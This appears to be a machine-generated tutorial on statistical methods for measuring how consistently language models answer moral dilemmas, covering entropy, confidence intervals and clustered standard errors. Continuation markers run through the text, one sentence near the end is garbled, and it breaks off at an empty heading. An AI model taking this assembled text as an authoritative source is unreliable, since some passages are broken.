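The modal share is the share of the most common answer, or the largest pᵢ. It ranges from 1/k, when all categories are equally common, to 1, when every reply is the same. Here it is 0.353, and the minimum possible is 0.25.

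Normalised entropy measures how evenly the replies are spread:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Normalised entropy ranges from 0, when every reply is the same, to 1, when all categories are equally common. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy for GPT-4o is 1.92 bits. The maximum for four categories is 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.96.

The chance that two runs disagree is

1 − Σ pᵢ²

Each pᵢ² is the probability that two independent runs both give an answer in category i. For GPT-4o, the squares add up to 0.28, so the probability that two runs disagree is 0.72. This probability can range from 0 to 1 − 1/k, which is 0.75 for four categories.

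The same calculations for other cells in Himmelreich's data give these values:

| Cell | Modal share | Normalised entropy | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 0.35 (Other) | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| o3, footbridge | 0.52 (N/A) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 0.89 (N/A) | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| o3, trolley | 0.87 (Yes) | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.96 (No) | 0.13 | 0.08 |

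O3 on the trolley problem and o3-mini on the footbridge problem are about equally consistent, but o3 mostly answers Yes and o3-mini mostly refuses. Which of the two ranks as more consistent depends on the measure, because entropy gives more weight to rare categories.

All three measures depend on the choice of categories. Switching to Himmelreich's stricter refusal classifier lowers GPT-4o's normalised entropy on the trolley problem from 0.96 to 0.87 and its chance of disagreement from 0.72 to 0.67. Among the Yes and No replies alone, the chance of disagreement is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two categories.

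The result also depends on which replies go into the calculation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' moral explanations into six stages of moral development and found an average entropy of 1.82 bits, or 0.70 after normalisation. It computed one entropy per model, so both differences between dilemmas and differences between runs can raise the figure.

### How a few runs mislead

If a model answers Yes to a dilemma 70% of the time and No otherwise, three runs will all agree 37% of the time. The probability of three Yes answers is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the probability of three No answers is 0.3³, or 0.027. Ten runs would all agree only 3% of the time.

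The Effective Altruism Forum post *do language models have consistent moral views* put ten dilemmas to three models as yes/no questions, three times each, and then repeated the questions after presenting a strong counterargument. It counted three Yes replies before the counterargument and three after it as stability. But a model that says Yes 90% of the time, regardless of the counterargument, would give six Yes replies only 53% of the time, so the test would often mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the argument. The test can also miss variation. If a model's true rate of Yes replies were 70% on all ten dilemmas, about four of them would still produce three identical answers before the counterargument.

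Three runs per dilemma are more useful when a study has many dilemmas and needs only an average. If there are two possible verdicts and p is the probability of one of them, the chance that three runs don't all agree is 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times the chance that two runs disagree, 2p(1 − p). Madur's comparison of reasoning settings used three runs on each of 100 scenarios, and the verdict changed on at most 7. Two runs would therefore disagree on fewer than 5% of the scenarios on average. The data are much less informative about any one scenario, because a scenario with a true split of 90 to 10 would still produce three matching verdicts 73% of the time.

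Entropy computed from few runs is too low on average, because small samples miss rare categories and make the shares look more uneven than they are. A single run always has an entropy of zero. Three runs can cover at most three categories, so their normalised entropy over four categories cannot exceed 0.79. Repeated samples from GPT-4o's trolley distribution would have an average normalised entropy of 0.53 with three runs, 0.83 with ten and 0.95 with 100, compared with the true value of 0.96. For large samples, the shortfall is roughly (k − 1)/(2n ln k), where k is the number of categories and n is the number of runs. Two models that behave identically can therefore show different entropies if one has more runs than the other.

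The chance of disagreement avoids this bias if researchers compute it as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. For GPT-4o, this share would average 0.72 regardless of the number of runs. A single estimate from three runs would still be very rough, because it can only be 0, 0.67 or 1.

### Consistency on a scale

The modal share from a few runs is too high on average, which affects how to interpret a large study of medical dilemmas. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who needed the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, one of whom had a harmful habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking. It tested 12 models at temperature 1, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration went through ten sessions per condition. Eight conditions combined a habit with a statement that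 the patient had stopped or continued, and 18 combined a habit with a description of what the patient knew about the risks. This made 4,940 sessions in all for the kidney cases.

In each session, the model rated how responsible the patient was. A configuration's modal share is the percentage of its sessions that gave its most common rating. On a five-point scale, the median modal share across configurations was 84% for responsibility for the habit and 68% for responsibility for missing out on treatment. On a seven-point scale, the medians ranged from 63% to 73%.

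Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance baselines of 20% (1/5) and 14% (1/7). A model answering at random would approach those values only over a very large number of runs. In ten runs, the most common option would make up about 38% of its answers on a five-point scale and 32% on a seven-point scale, because some options come up more often than others by chance. The models' answers were still much more consistent than random ones, but by a smaller margin than the published baselines suggest.

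Each session was also a single conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers, and one unusual rating might influence the next. When the researchers asked each question in isolation, the overall results were qualitatively the same.

The models were more uniform when they had to decide who should receive the kidney. Across all configurations, they chose random selection in 82.6% of answers, whereas 67.6% of human participants chose the patient without the harmful habit. But a model that answered one dilemma consistently could answer a similar one differently. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose random selection in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but gave the treatment to the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement trials. This may be because smoking made recovery from hip surgery riskier but had not caused the condition.

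### Test-retest agreement

Test-retest agreement measures consistency over a whole set of dilemmas. Researchers ask every question twice and calculate the share that get the same answer both times. If runs are independent, the expected agreement on each dilemma is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. For GPT-4o this is 0.28 on the trolley problem and 0.92 on the footbridge, or 0.60 on average. Replacing the trolley problem with another dilemma that the model nearly always answers the same way would raise the average above 0.9 without any change in the model.

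For ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between questions and not between repetitions of the same question:

variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between repetitions)

It is 1 when each question gets the same rating every time, and 0 when ratings differ no more between questions than between repetitions of the same question. Estimates from small samples can fall slightly below zero.

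*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model rated the wrongness of the behaviour in 90 short scenarios on a five-point scale, five times within five hours. The ICC ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4, which means that 77% of the variance in GPT-4's ratings reflected differences between scenarios and 23% changes between repetitions.

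The study also reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the average of several ratings and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. These higher values are not additional evidence of stability, because with m repetitions alpha equals m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC). Five repetitions therefore turn Gemini's ICC of 0.51 into an alpha of 0.84. The ICC is more relevant to a user who asks once, and alpha to a researcher who averages all five ratings. This form of the ICC also excludes uniform shifts, so it would stay the same if a model rated every scenario one point more harshly in one repetition.

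A model can have a low ICC even if its ratings change little. Gemini's ICC was only 0.05 for scenarios about loyalty. If a model rates almost every loyalty scenario 2 out of 4, there is little variance between scenarios, and even rare changes to 1 or 3 will produce an ICC near zero. Distinguishing this from real instability requires knowing how many scale points the ratings typically change by.

Oliver and colleagues used the models' public chat windows and report a temperature of 0, although such windows don't normally offer that setting. They shuffled the scenarios before each repetition and entered them in one conversation. Question order may therefore explain some of the differences between repetitions, which makes the ICC a conservative estimate of consistency between identical runs.

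### Contradictions within a conversation

*TrolleyBench* (2025) tests whether models answer yes/no dilemmas consistently when asked clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions. It covers DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small-32B, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, and measures contradictions and variability in their responses with an Ethical Consistency Index and an entropy-based Inconsistency Score. The models were moderately consistent, and the paper describes their ethical stances as steerable but fragile.

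A model can contradict its earlier answer after a follow-up question by chance. If it says Yes 70% of the time and draws each answer independently, it will contradict itself in 42% of pairs, even if the follow-up has no influence. Within a conversation, the earlier answer is also in the model's context, which probably makes its answers more consistent than they would be across separate runs. A fair baseline would therefore repeat the original question in place of the follow-up.

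In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions. They would allow a model to be inconsistent for recognisable moral or contextual reasons if it makes those reasons transparent. A model that changes its answer after a clarifying question could meet this standard. Different answers to an identical prompt would be harder to justify, because nothing about the case has changed. An even split might reflect real uncertainty about a hard dilemma, but a user who asks once sees only a definite Yes or No.

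### Models that return probabilities

Decision models return a probability for each option and write no text. They compute the probabilities in a single pass, which eliminates random draws and diverging chains of reasoning, two of the causes of variation. They also need far fewer runs, since estimating a probability of 0.69 to within three percentage points by counting replies would take about 900.

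For *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), Havinga twice sent Jev, a commercial decision model, the same 9,450 requests about decisions such as loans and visas. Jev's top answer changed in 135 cases, or 1.4%. Five open decision models, which Havinga ran locally one request at a time, repeated their answers exactly. This suggests that Jev's variation comes from how its maker serves it.

A rate of 1.4% is small but can matter when the effect under study is also small. When Havinga changed a man to a woman to test whether gender affected the decision, between 1.1% and 3.5% of top answers changed, depending on the model. Some of the changes in Jev's answers may therefore have had nothing to do with gender.

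Small differences between runs matter most when the options are nearly tied. Landes asked Jev three times whether to push its own server off a footbridge to save five people. The scores for pushing were 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51, and the recorded choice changed between runs. On a different prompt, the scores were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72, which vary about as much but always favour the same action.

Counting only the top answers can also make a weak preference look strong. Havinga asked the open model clef-flash to guess who had written children's phrases with no clue to gender. The model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 relative to "boy", but "girl" was the top answer in 89% of the cases where it chose one of the two.

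These probabilities may also differ from the rates at which a model that writes out its answers would give each one. Havinga cites evidence that the probabilities a language model gives the first token of its reply often don't match the answer it then writes.

Repeating an identical prompt does not reduce the variation between wordings. When Landes asked Jev to choose between its own server and the lives of 20 people, Jev kept the server in 16 of 48 versions of the prompt. Havinga accounted for this variation by replacing the repeated chats in the original gender studies with chats that varied the wording, option order and scale direction.

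## Confidence intervals for one model on one dilemma

GPT-4o answered Yes to the trolley prompt in 303 of 1,000 runs. Another 1,000 runs in the same session would probably have produced a slightly different count, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a researcher repeated the session many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true rate of Yes answers. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage, and for the most common formula it is often well below 95%.

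### The normal approximation

Let p be the true probability of a Yes and p̂ the observed share of Yes replies in n runs. If the runs are independent and p stays fixed, p̂ varies between sessions with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is large, p̂ follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, by a result known as the central limit theorem. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. In 95% of sessions, p̂ is therefore within 1.96 standard errors of p, which also means that p is within that distance of p̂. Since p is unknown, the textbook formula puts p̂ in its place in the standard error:

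p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 303 Yes replies in 1,000, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the interval is 27.5% to 33.1%.

The formula gives misleading intervals near 0% and 100%. On 14 March, GPT-4o gave no Yes in 100 runs of the original footbridge prompt. With p̂ = 0, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. The same model had answered Yes once in 1,000 runs nine days earlier, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no Yes in 100 runs about 90% of the time. When the count is above zero but very small, the interval can include negative rates, which are impossible. O3-mini answered Yes to the same prompt in 2 of 100 runs, and its interval is −0.7% to 4.7%.

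Such counts are common in studies of dilemmas. Himmelreich published results for 44 cells of 100 runs, one for each combination of four models and eleven wordings (seven of the trolley problem and four of the footbridge dilemma). In 21 cells, the number of Yes replies was 0 or 100, so the normal interval has zero width. In another six, the interval extends below 0% or above 100%. Newer models also produce extreme counts. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent a message from an injured user to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, with 30 runs per cell. They counted the replies that contained each of five protective responses, such as advice to see a doctor. Of the 60 counts, 27 were 0 or 30.

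The normal interval can be unreliable even when its limits look sensible. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 observations, coverage of the nominal 95% interval is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Adding observations can also lower coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one Yes, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper limit of their intervals is just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592, so the intervals no longer contain the true rate.

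### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids putting p̂ in place of p in the standard error. It contains every value of p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this value of p implies. Finding the limits means solving a quadratic equation, which gives

(x + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where x is the number of Yes replies and z is 1.96. On 14 March, GPT-4o gave 14 Yes replies in 100 runs of the trolley prompt. The formula becomes (15.92 ± 7.07)/103.84, or 8.5% to 22.1%. The interval extends further above 14% than below it, because a true rate of 22% would produce more variation between sessions than a true rate of 8.5%. With no Yes replies, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 runs.

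The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more Yes replies would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software usually finds the limits as quantiles of a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(q, a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the limits are

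B(0.025, x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975, x + 1, n − x)

If none of the replies is Yes, the upper limit can be calculated without software. The chance of n replies without a Yes is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of a Yes on each run. Setting this to 0.025 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 runs.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian. It updates a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about p before seeing data. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution, or posterior, after x Yes replies in n runs is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. It is called a credible interval, and given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that p lies inside it. The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval is how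 often the method produces an interval containing p over repeated sessions, although people often read it as the probability that p lies inside the one interval they computed. The Jeffreys interval is a popular variant of the Beta-posterior interval that adds ½ instead of 1 to each count.

These are the results for the three counts above and for ten Yes replies in ten runs, in per cent:

| Yes replies | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
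|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 in 1,000 | 27.5–33.1 | 27.5–33.2 | 27.5–33.3 | 27.5–33.2 |
| 14 in 100 | 7.2–20.8 | 8.5–22.1 | 7.9–22.4 | 8.6–22.2 |
| 0 in 100 | 0–0 | 0–3.7 | 0–3.6 | 0.03–3.6 |
| 10 in 10 | 100–100 | 72.2–100 | 69.2–100 | 71.5–99.8 |

When a model answers Yes in 0 of 100 runs, the Beta interval excludes zero only because it cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end. The exclusion is not evidence that the model sometimes answers Yes, and Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to zero in this case.

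### Which interval to use

With hundreds of runs and a rate well away from 0% and 100%, the choice between the normal and Wilson intervals matters little. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* gives an example in which the normal interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. The choice matters more in small samples. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, with 20 observations, the nominal 95% normal interval has an average coverage of 85.1%, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson interval.

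For up to 40 observations, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals. They consider Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless a study needs a guarantee that coverage never falls below 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) shows that this guarantee makes Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than approximate ones by about 1/n, which is one percentage point for 100 runs and a tenth of a point for 1,000. Thulin also points out that approximate intervals can fall short of 95% coverage. With 250 observations, coverage falls to about 93% for Wilson and about 88% for Jeffreys at some true rates between 1% and 99%.

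The Wilson interval's coverage is weakest mostly near 0% and 100%, where many dilemma results lie. Suppose a model's true Yes rate is just under 0.18%. In 100 runs, it will give at least one Yes about 16% of the time. The Wilson interval for even one Yes starts at 0.18%, above the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. Clopper–Pearson is therefore safer for claims about rare answers, such as "this model almost never endorses pushing the man", and its extra width is a minor drawback.

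The Wilson interval is a good default in all other cases. Researchers can also use evalstats, a package that selects an interval method based on the type of data and the sample size. Arawjo (2026) designed it using simulations of small AI evaluations, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The Beta posterior is most useful when the researcher wants to use the rate in a further calculation, as with the four answer categories below.

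### What ten identical answers rule out

A model with a true Yes rate of 69.2% would answer Yes ten times in a row 2.5% of the time. Ten identical answers are therefore evidence against any lower rate, but they are compatible with considerable variation. A model that answers Yes 80% of the time would still give ten in a row in about 11% of sessions. If the researcher had decided in advance to test only for low rates, the lower limit would be 74.1%, because the full 5% of permitted error could be assigned to that side.

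By the Clopper–Pearson formula, it takes 72 identical replies to rule out a minority answer with a true share above 5%, and 368 to rule out one with a share above 1%. O3-mini answered Yes to the trolley prompt in all 1,000 runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.4% on the combined share of all other replies.

Zero counts in moderately small samples also need cautious wording. *Not the Same Protector* describes questions about the user's safety as "categorically absent" from API responses because none of the four models asked one in its 30 runs. The Wilson upper limit for any one model is 11.4%, so it might ask one in about 10% of runs. The contrast with Claude's voice interface, where 22 of 30 replies included such a question, is still far too large to be chance. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

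### Simulations with known rates

Researchers can't check coverage on real models because the true rates are unknown, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper about using the central limit theorem (CLT) on small samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. They then computed several kinds of interval for each dataset, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds, and the results barely changed.

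Even with 100 observations, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulated observations were answers to different test questions, but the calculation is the same for repeated runs of one dilemma. The design favours the Beta interval because the simulation drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem soon faded as the samples grew. For dilemmas, 92.5% may be too high for the normal interval, because uniform draws produce far fewer rates near 0% and 100% than Himmelreich found.

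### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. A program draws n observations at random from the n in the data, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the Yes rate in this sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

For yes/no data, resampling has the same main flaw as the normal interval, because it treats the observed rate as the true one. With 14 Yes replies in 100 runs, the resampled counts follow a binomial distribution with a rate of 14%, and the interval is 8% to 21%. With no Yes replies, every resample also contains none, so the interval has zero width, as the normal interval does.

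If a model answers Yes 90% of the time, a set of ten runs has a 35% chance of being all Yes. The bootstrap interval is then 100% to 100%, which misses the true rate, so coverage can't exceed 65%. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because resampling ten Yes answers can only produce Yes answers. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, even with 10,000 resamples per dataset. Arawjo also warns against using them with fewer than 100 observations.

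### Four answer categories together

The intervals so far treat every reply as either Yes or not Yes, but GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies fell into four categories: Yes, No, Other and N/A. A researcher could compute a separate 95% interval for each category's proportion, but the chance that at least one of the four intervals excludes the true proportion could then be as high as 20%.

The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the categories. Each interval gets a confidence level of 98.75%, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.50 in the Wilson formula:

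| Category | Observed share | Joint 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30.3% | 26.8–34.0% |
| No | 20.7% | 17.7–24.1% |
| Other | 35.3% | 31.6–39.2% |
| N/A | 13.7% | 11.2–16.6% |

Applying the same correction to Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantees the joint coverage. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) gives the argument for a related sampling problem. Other formulas are simpler and more cautious. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) uses one by Fitzpatrick and Scott that gives every category the same margin, which at 95% confidence is 1.13/√n, or 3.6 percentage points for 1,000 runs. An earlier formula by Quesenberry and Hurst raises z to 2.80 for four categories, and *Declarative Statistics* (2017) notes that it is conservative.

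Comparing two categories requires a different calculation because a reply counted in one cannot be counted in the other. The standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ from one sample of n replies is √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n). GPT-4o's Other share exceeded its Yes share by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 10 points, so the data are only just compatible with equal shares. Treating the two shares as if they came from separate samples would give an interval of 0.9 to 9.1 points, and Other would seem clearly more common.

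A Bayesian model handles such questions without a new formula for each. For evaluations with four possible outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories. With a uniform prior, the posterior for GPT-4o is Dirichlet(304, 208, 354, 138), where each parameter is the observed count plus one. A computer can draw thousands of sets of four shares from this posterior, calculate any quantity of interest from each set and take the middle 95% of the results. For the Yes rate among replies that made a choice, this gives an interval of 55.1% to 63.6%. It is wider than the interval for the Yes share of all runs because only 510 runs made a choice.

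### What the interval covers

For GPT-4o, the interval of 27.5% to 33.1% estimates the share of Yes replies that would result from an unlimited number of further calls with the same prompt, to the same system, in the same period. It does not account for uncertainty in how replies were sorted into categories. Himmelreich lists as a limitation that repeated samples from one model are not independent. Within a cell, separate calls can still be independent draws from one distribution, as these formulas require, but they are not independent evidence about anything broader, such as the model's answers to other dilemmas. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), for example, reports Wilson intervals but warns that they are too narrow when trials share a prompt.

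A smaller repeat session of 100 runs would have its own random variation, so its Yes rate could fall outside the confidence interval even if nothing about the system had changed. In 95% of such sessions, the rate would be between about 21% and 40%. GPT-4o's 14% on 14 March was outside even this wider range, so chance variation between runs is a poor explanation for the drop.

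## Why repeated runs do not count as independent evidence

Pooling Himmelreich's 2,000 GPT-4o-mini runs on the trolley problem (99.2% Yes) and the footbridge dilemma (7.7% Yes) gives a utilitarian rate of 53.5%, with a 95% interval of 51.3% to 55.6%. The interval is narrow, but the rates for both dilemmas fall far outside it, and it would poorly predict the model's rate on a third dilemma.

Pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984, is the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of many. If a researcher measures 100 leaves on each of ten trees, the 1,000 measurements describe those ten trees very precisely but leave much more uncertainty about the forest. Similarly, a thousand calls on ten dilemmas accurately estimate a model's answer rates on those ten, but they are weaker evidence about its moral outlook, which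 concerns its answers to dilemmas in general.

### Two sources of variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions from the uncertainty that comes from random replies. Suppose a researcher draws n dilemmas at random from a large population of similar ones and runs each K times. Let x be the model's true Yes rate on a dilemma, and let σ² be the variance of a single reply to it, which is x(1 − x). The variance of the average over all the runs is

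Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the true rates differ between dilemmas, and E[σ²] is the variance between runs of the same dilemma, averaged over dilemmas. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Extra runs reduce only the E[σ²]/K term, whereas extra dilemmas reduce both terms.

For example, suppose a model's true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a study uses 10 dilemmas with 100 runs each. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Three different standard errors are possible for the overall utilitarian rate:

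| Standard error | Calculation | How far would the average typically land from its true value... |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | √((1/6)/1,000) | if the researcher ran the same ten dilemmas again? |
| 0.016 | √((1/12 + 1/6)/1,000) | if the researcher ran 1,000 different dilemmas once each? |
| 0.092 | √((1/12 + 1/600)/10) | if the researcher drew ten new dilemmas and ran each 100 times? |

Pooling all the calls and using the textbook formula, √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), gives a standard error of 0.016. This would be correct for a study with 1,000 dilemmas, but this study has ten. It is slightly too large for a claim about those ten dilemmas, because it includes the differences between them, and almost six times too small for a claim about dilemmas of this kind in general. With an average of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 2.5 percentage points for the ten dilemmas and at least 18 points for dilemmas of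 this kind.

More runs per dilemma do little to reduce the uncertainty in the wider claim. Increasing the number of runs per dilemma, K, from 100 to 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.092 to 0.091, and using 10 runs would raise it only to 0.100. Miller therefore recommends choosing K so that E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), which in this example means that K should be much larger than 2. If a model answers in one token and its token probabilities are available, a researcher can use them to remove the run-to-run term, but the standard error would still be 0.091.

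### The design effect

In this notation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of replies to the same dilemma is ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]), or 1/3 in the example. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With K runs per dilemma, the design effect is

1 + (K − 1)ρ

With 100 runs per dilemma and a ρ of 1/3, the design effect is 34. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 0.016 by √34 gives 0.092, the same answer as before. Dividing the 1,000 runs by 34 gives an effective sample size of about 29, so the runs are as informative about dilemmas of this kind as one run on each of 29 different dilemmas. More runs on the same 10 dilemmas cannot raise the effective sample size above 30, which is the number of dilemmas divided by ρ.

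Measured correlations are often higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On a subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten judgments of one item therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments.

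The correlation is close to its maximum of 1 when a model almost always repeats itself. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 225 short value dilemmas, such as choices between obedience and autonomy, mostly with 30 runs each at temperature 0. Replies to the same dilemma hardly varied. Treating one model's 6,750 replies as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small (roughly √30). They instead averaged the runs for each dilemma and used the dilemma as the unit of analysis.

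Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences in accuracy between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects and an average of about 859 questions per subject. The ICC of these differences within subjects had a median of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.036. With clusters of that size, the two values correspond to design effects of about 1.9 and 32. In a study with 1,000 runs per dilemma, an ICC of 0.001 would also double the variance.

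### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can account for clustering without estimating ρ first. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists have long used for data such as pupils within schools. For N replies in total, the clustered variance is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary pooled standard error, each s is the score of one reply (1 for Yes and 0 otherwise), and s̄ is the average score across all replies. The sum covers every ordered pair of different replies to the same dilemma. A pair adds to the variance when both scores fall on the same side of s̄. If replies to the same dilemma are no more alike than replies to different dilemmas, the products roughly cancel, leaving approximately the pooled standard error.

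When every dilemma has the same number of runs, the formula simplifies to

SE = √(Σ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)²) / n

Here x̄ᵢ is the average for dilemma i and x̄ is the overall average. This version uses only the dilemma averages, so a researcher with 1,000 runs on ten dilemmas can reduce the data to ten numbers before calculating the standard error.

Miller found that the adjustment roughly tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It increased the standard error by 88% for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and by 10% for the reading test RACE-H. MGSM is a useful comparison for dilemma studies because different wordings of one dilemma are as closely related as translations of one question.

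A multilevel model is an alternative that keeps the individual replies. It gives each dilemma its own baseline (a random intercept) and estimates how much the baselines vary. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared three such models, one with only a baseline for each dilemma and two that added effects of repetition. If every run is a fresh call, run 2 on one dilemma has no special connection to run 2 on another, so the simplest model should be enough. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed distracting text before moral scenarios. Any two replies could share a scenario, a distractor or both, so its model included random effects for both scenarios and distractors.

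### When dilemmas are fixed

The standard error of 0.092 is appropriate only for claims that generalize beyond the ten dilemmas. Many useful claims are about specific dilemmas, such as whether GPT-4o endorses pushing the man off the footbridge, or whether an update changed a model's answers to a standard set of 100 dilemmas. In both cases, the dilemmas are fixed, so variation between runs is the only source of sampling error.

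Didenko and colleagues cite a principle from the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that helps to separate these cases. Whether to adjust for clustering depends on how the researchers sampled units or assigned treatments, and correlation within clusters isn't a sufficient reason to adjust. Replies to the same dilemma nearly always resemble each other more than replies to different ones, but this doesn't make 0.013 wrong for the ten dilemmas. It becomes wrong when the conclusion also covers other dilemmas that the researcher could have used. For example, Pfeffer and colleagues ask in their title whether a smarter ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian. Their 4,000 calls measure the answers to two dilemmas well, but two dilemmas provide very little evidence about a general tendency.

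Dilemmas are also hard to treat as a sample because researchers almost never draw them at random. Miller asks readers to imagine an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, but researchers choose dilemmas because they are famous or because people disagree about them. Thomson's footbridge dilemma, for example, became famous partly because it contrasts with the trolley problem. A clustered standard error estimates how much the average would vary if researchers drew more dilemmas in the same way, but it doesn't account for bias in their choice. It therefore understates the uncertainty in a general claim, though by far less than 0.013 does. Reporting the rate for each dilemma separately avoids the need to imagine a larger population.

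The design effect can also mislead in comparisons between models. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so for estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 replies were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. But every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancel out when one model's average is subtracted from another's. According to the study, applying the same design effect to that comparison would increase the estimated uncertainty when the correction should reduce it.

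For such comparisons, Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two models on each question, then the standard error of those differences. If the models' true rates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and run-to-run variation is negligible, this method halves the variance compared with treating the two sets of questions as unrelated.

(The paper gives a third, but its formula gives half.) The differences still vary between dilemmas, so the number of dilemmas limits what the comparison can establish.

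### The Greatest Good Benchmark

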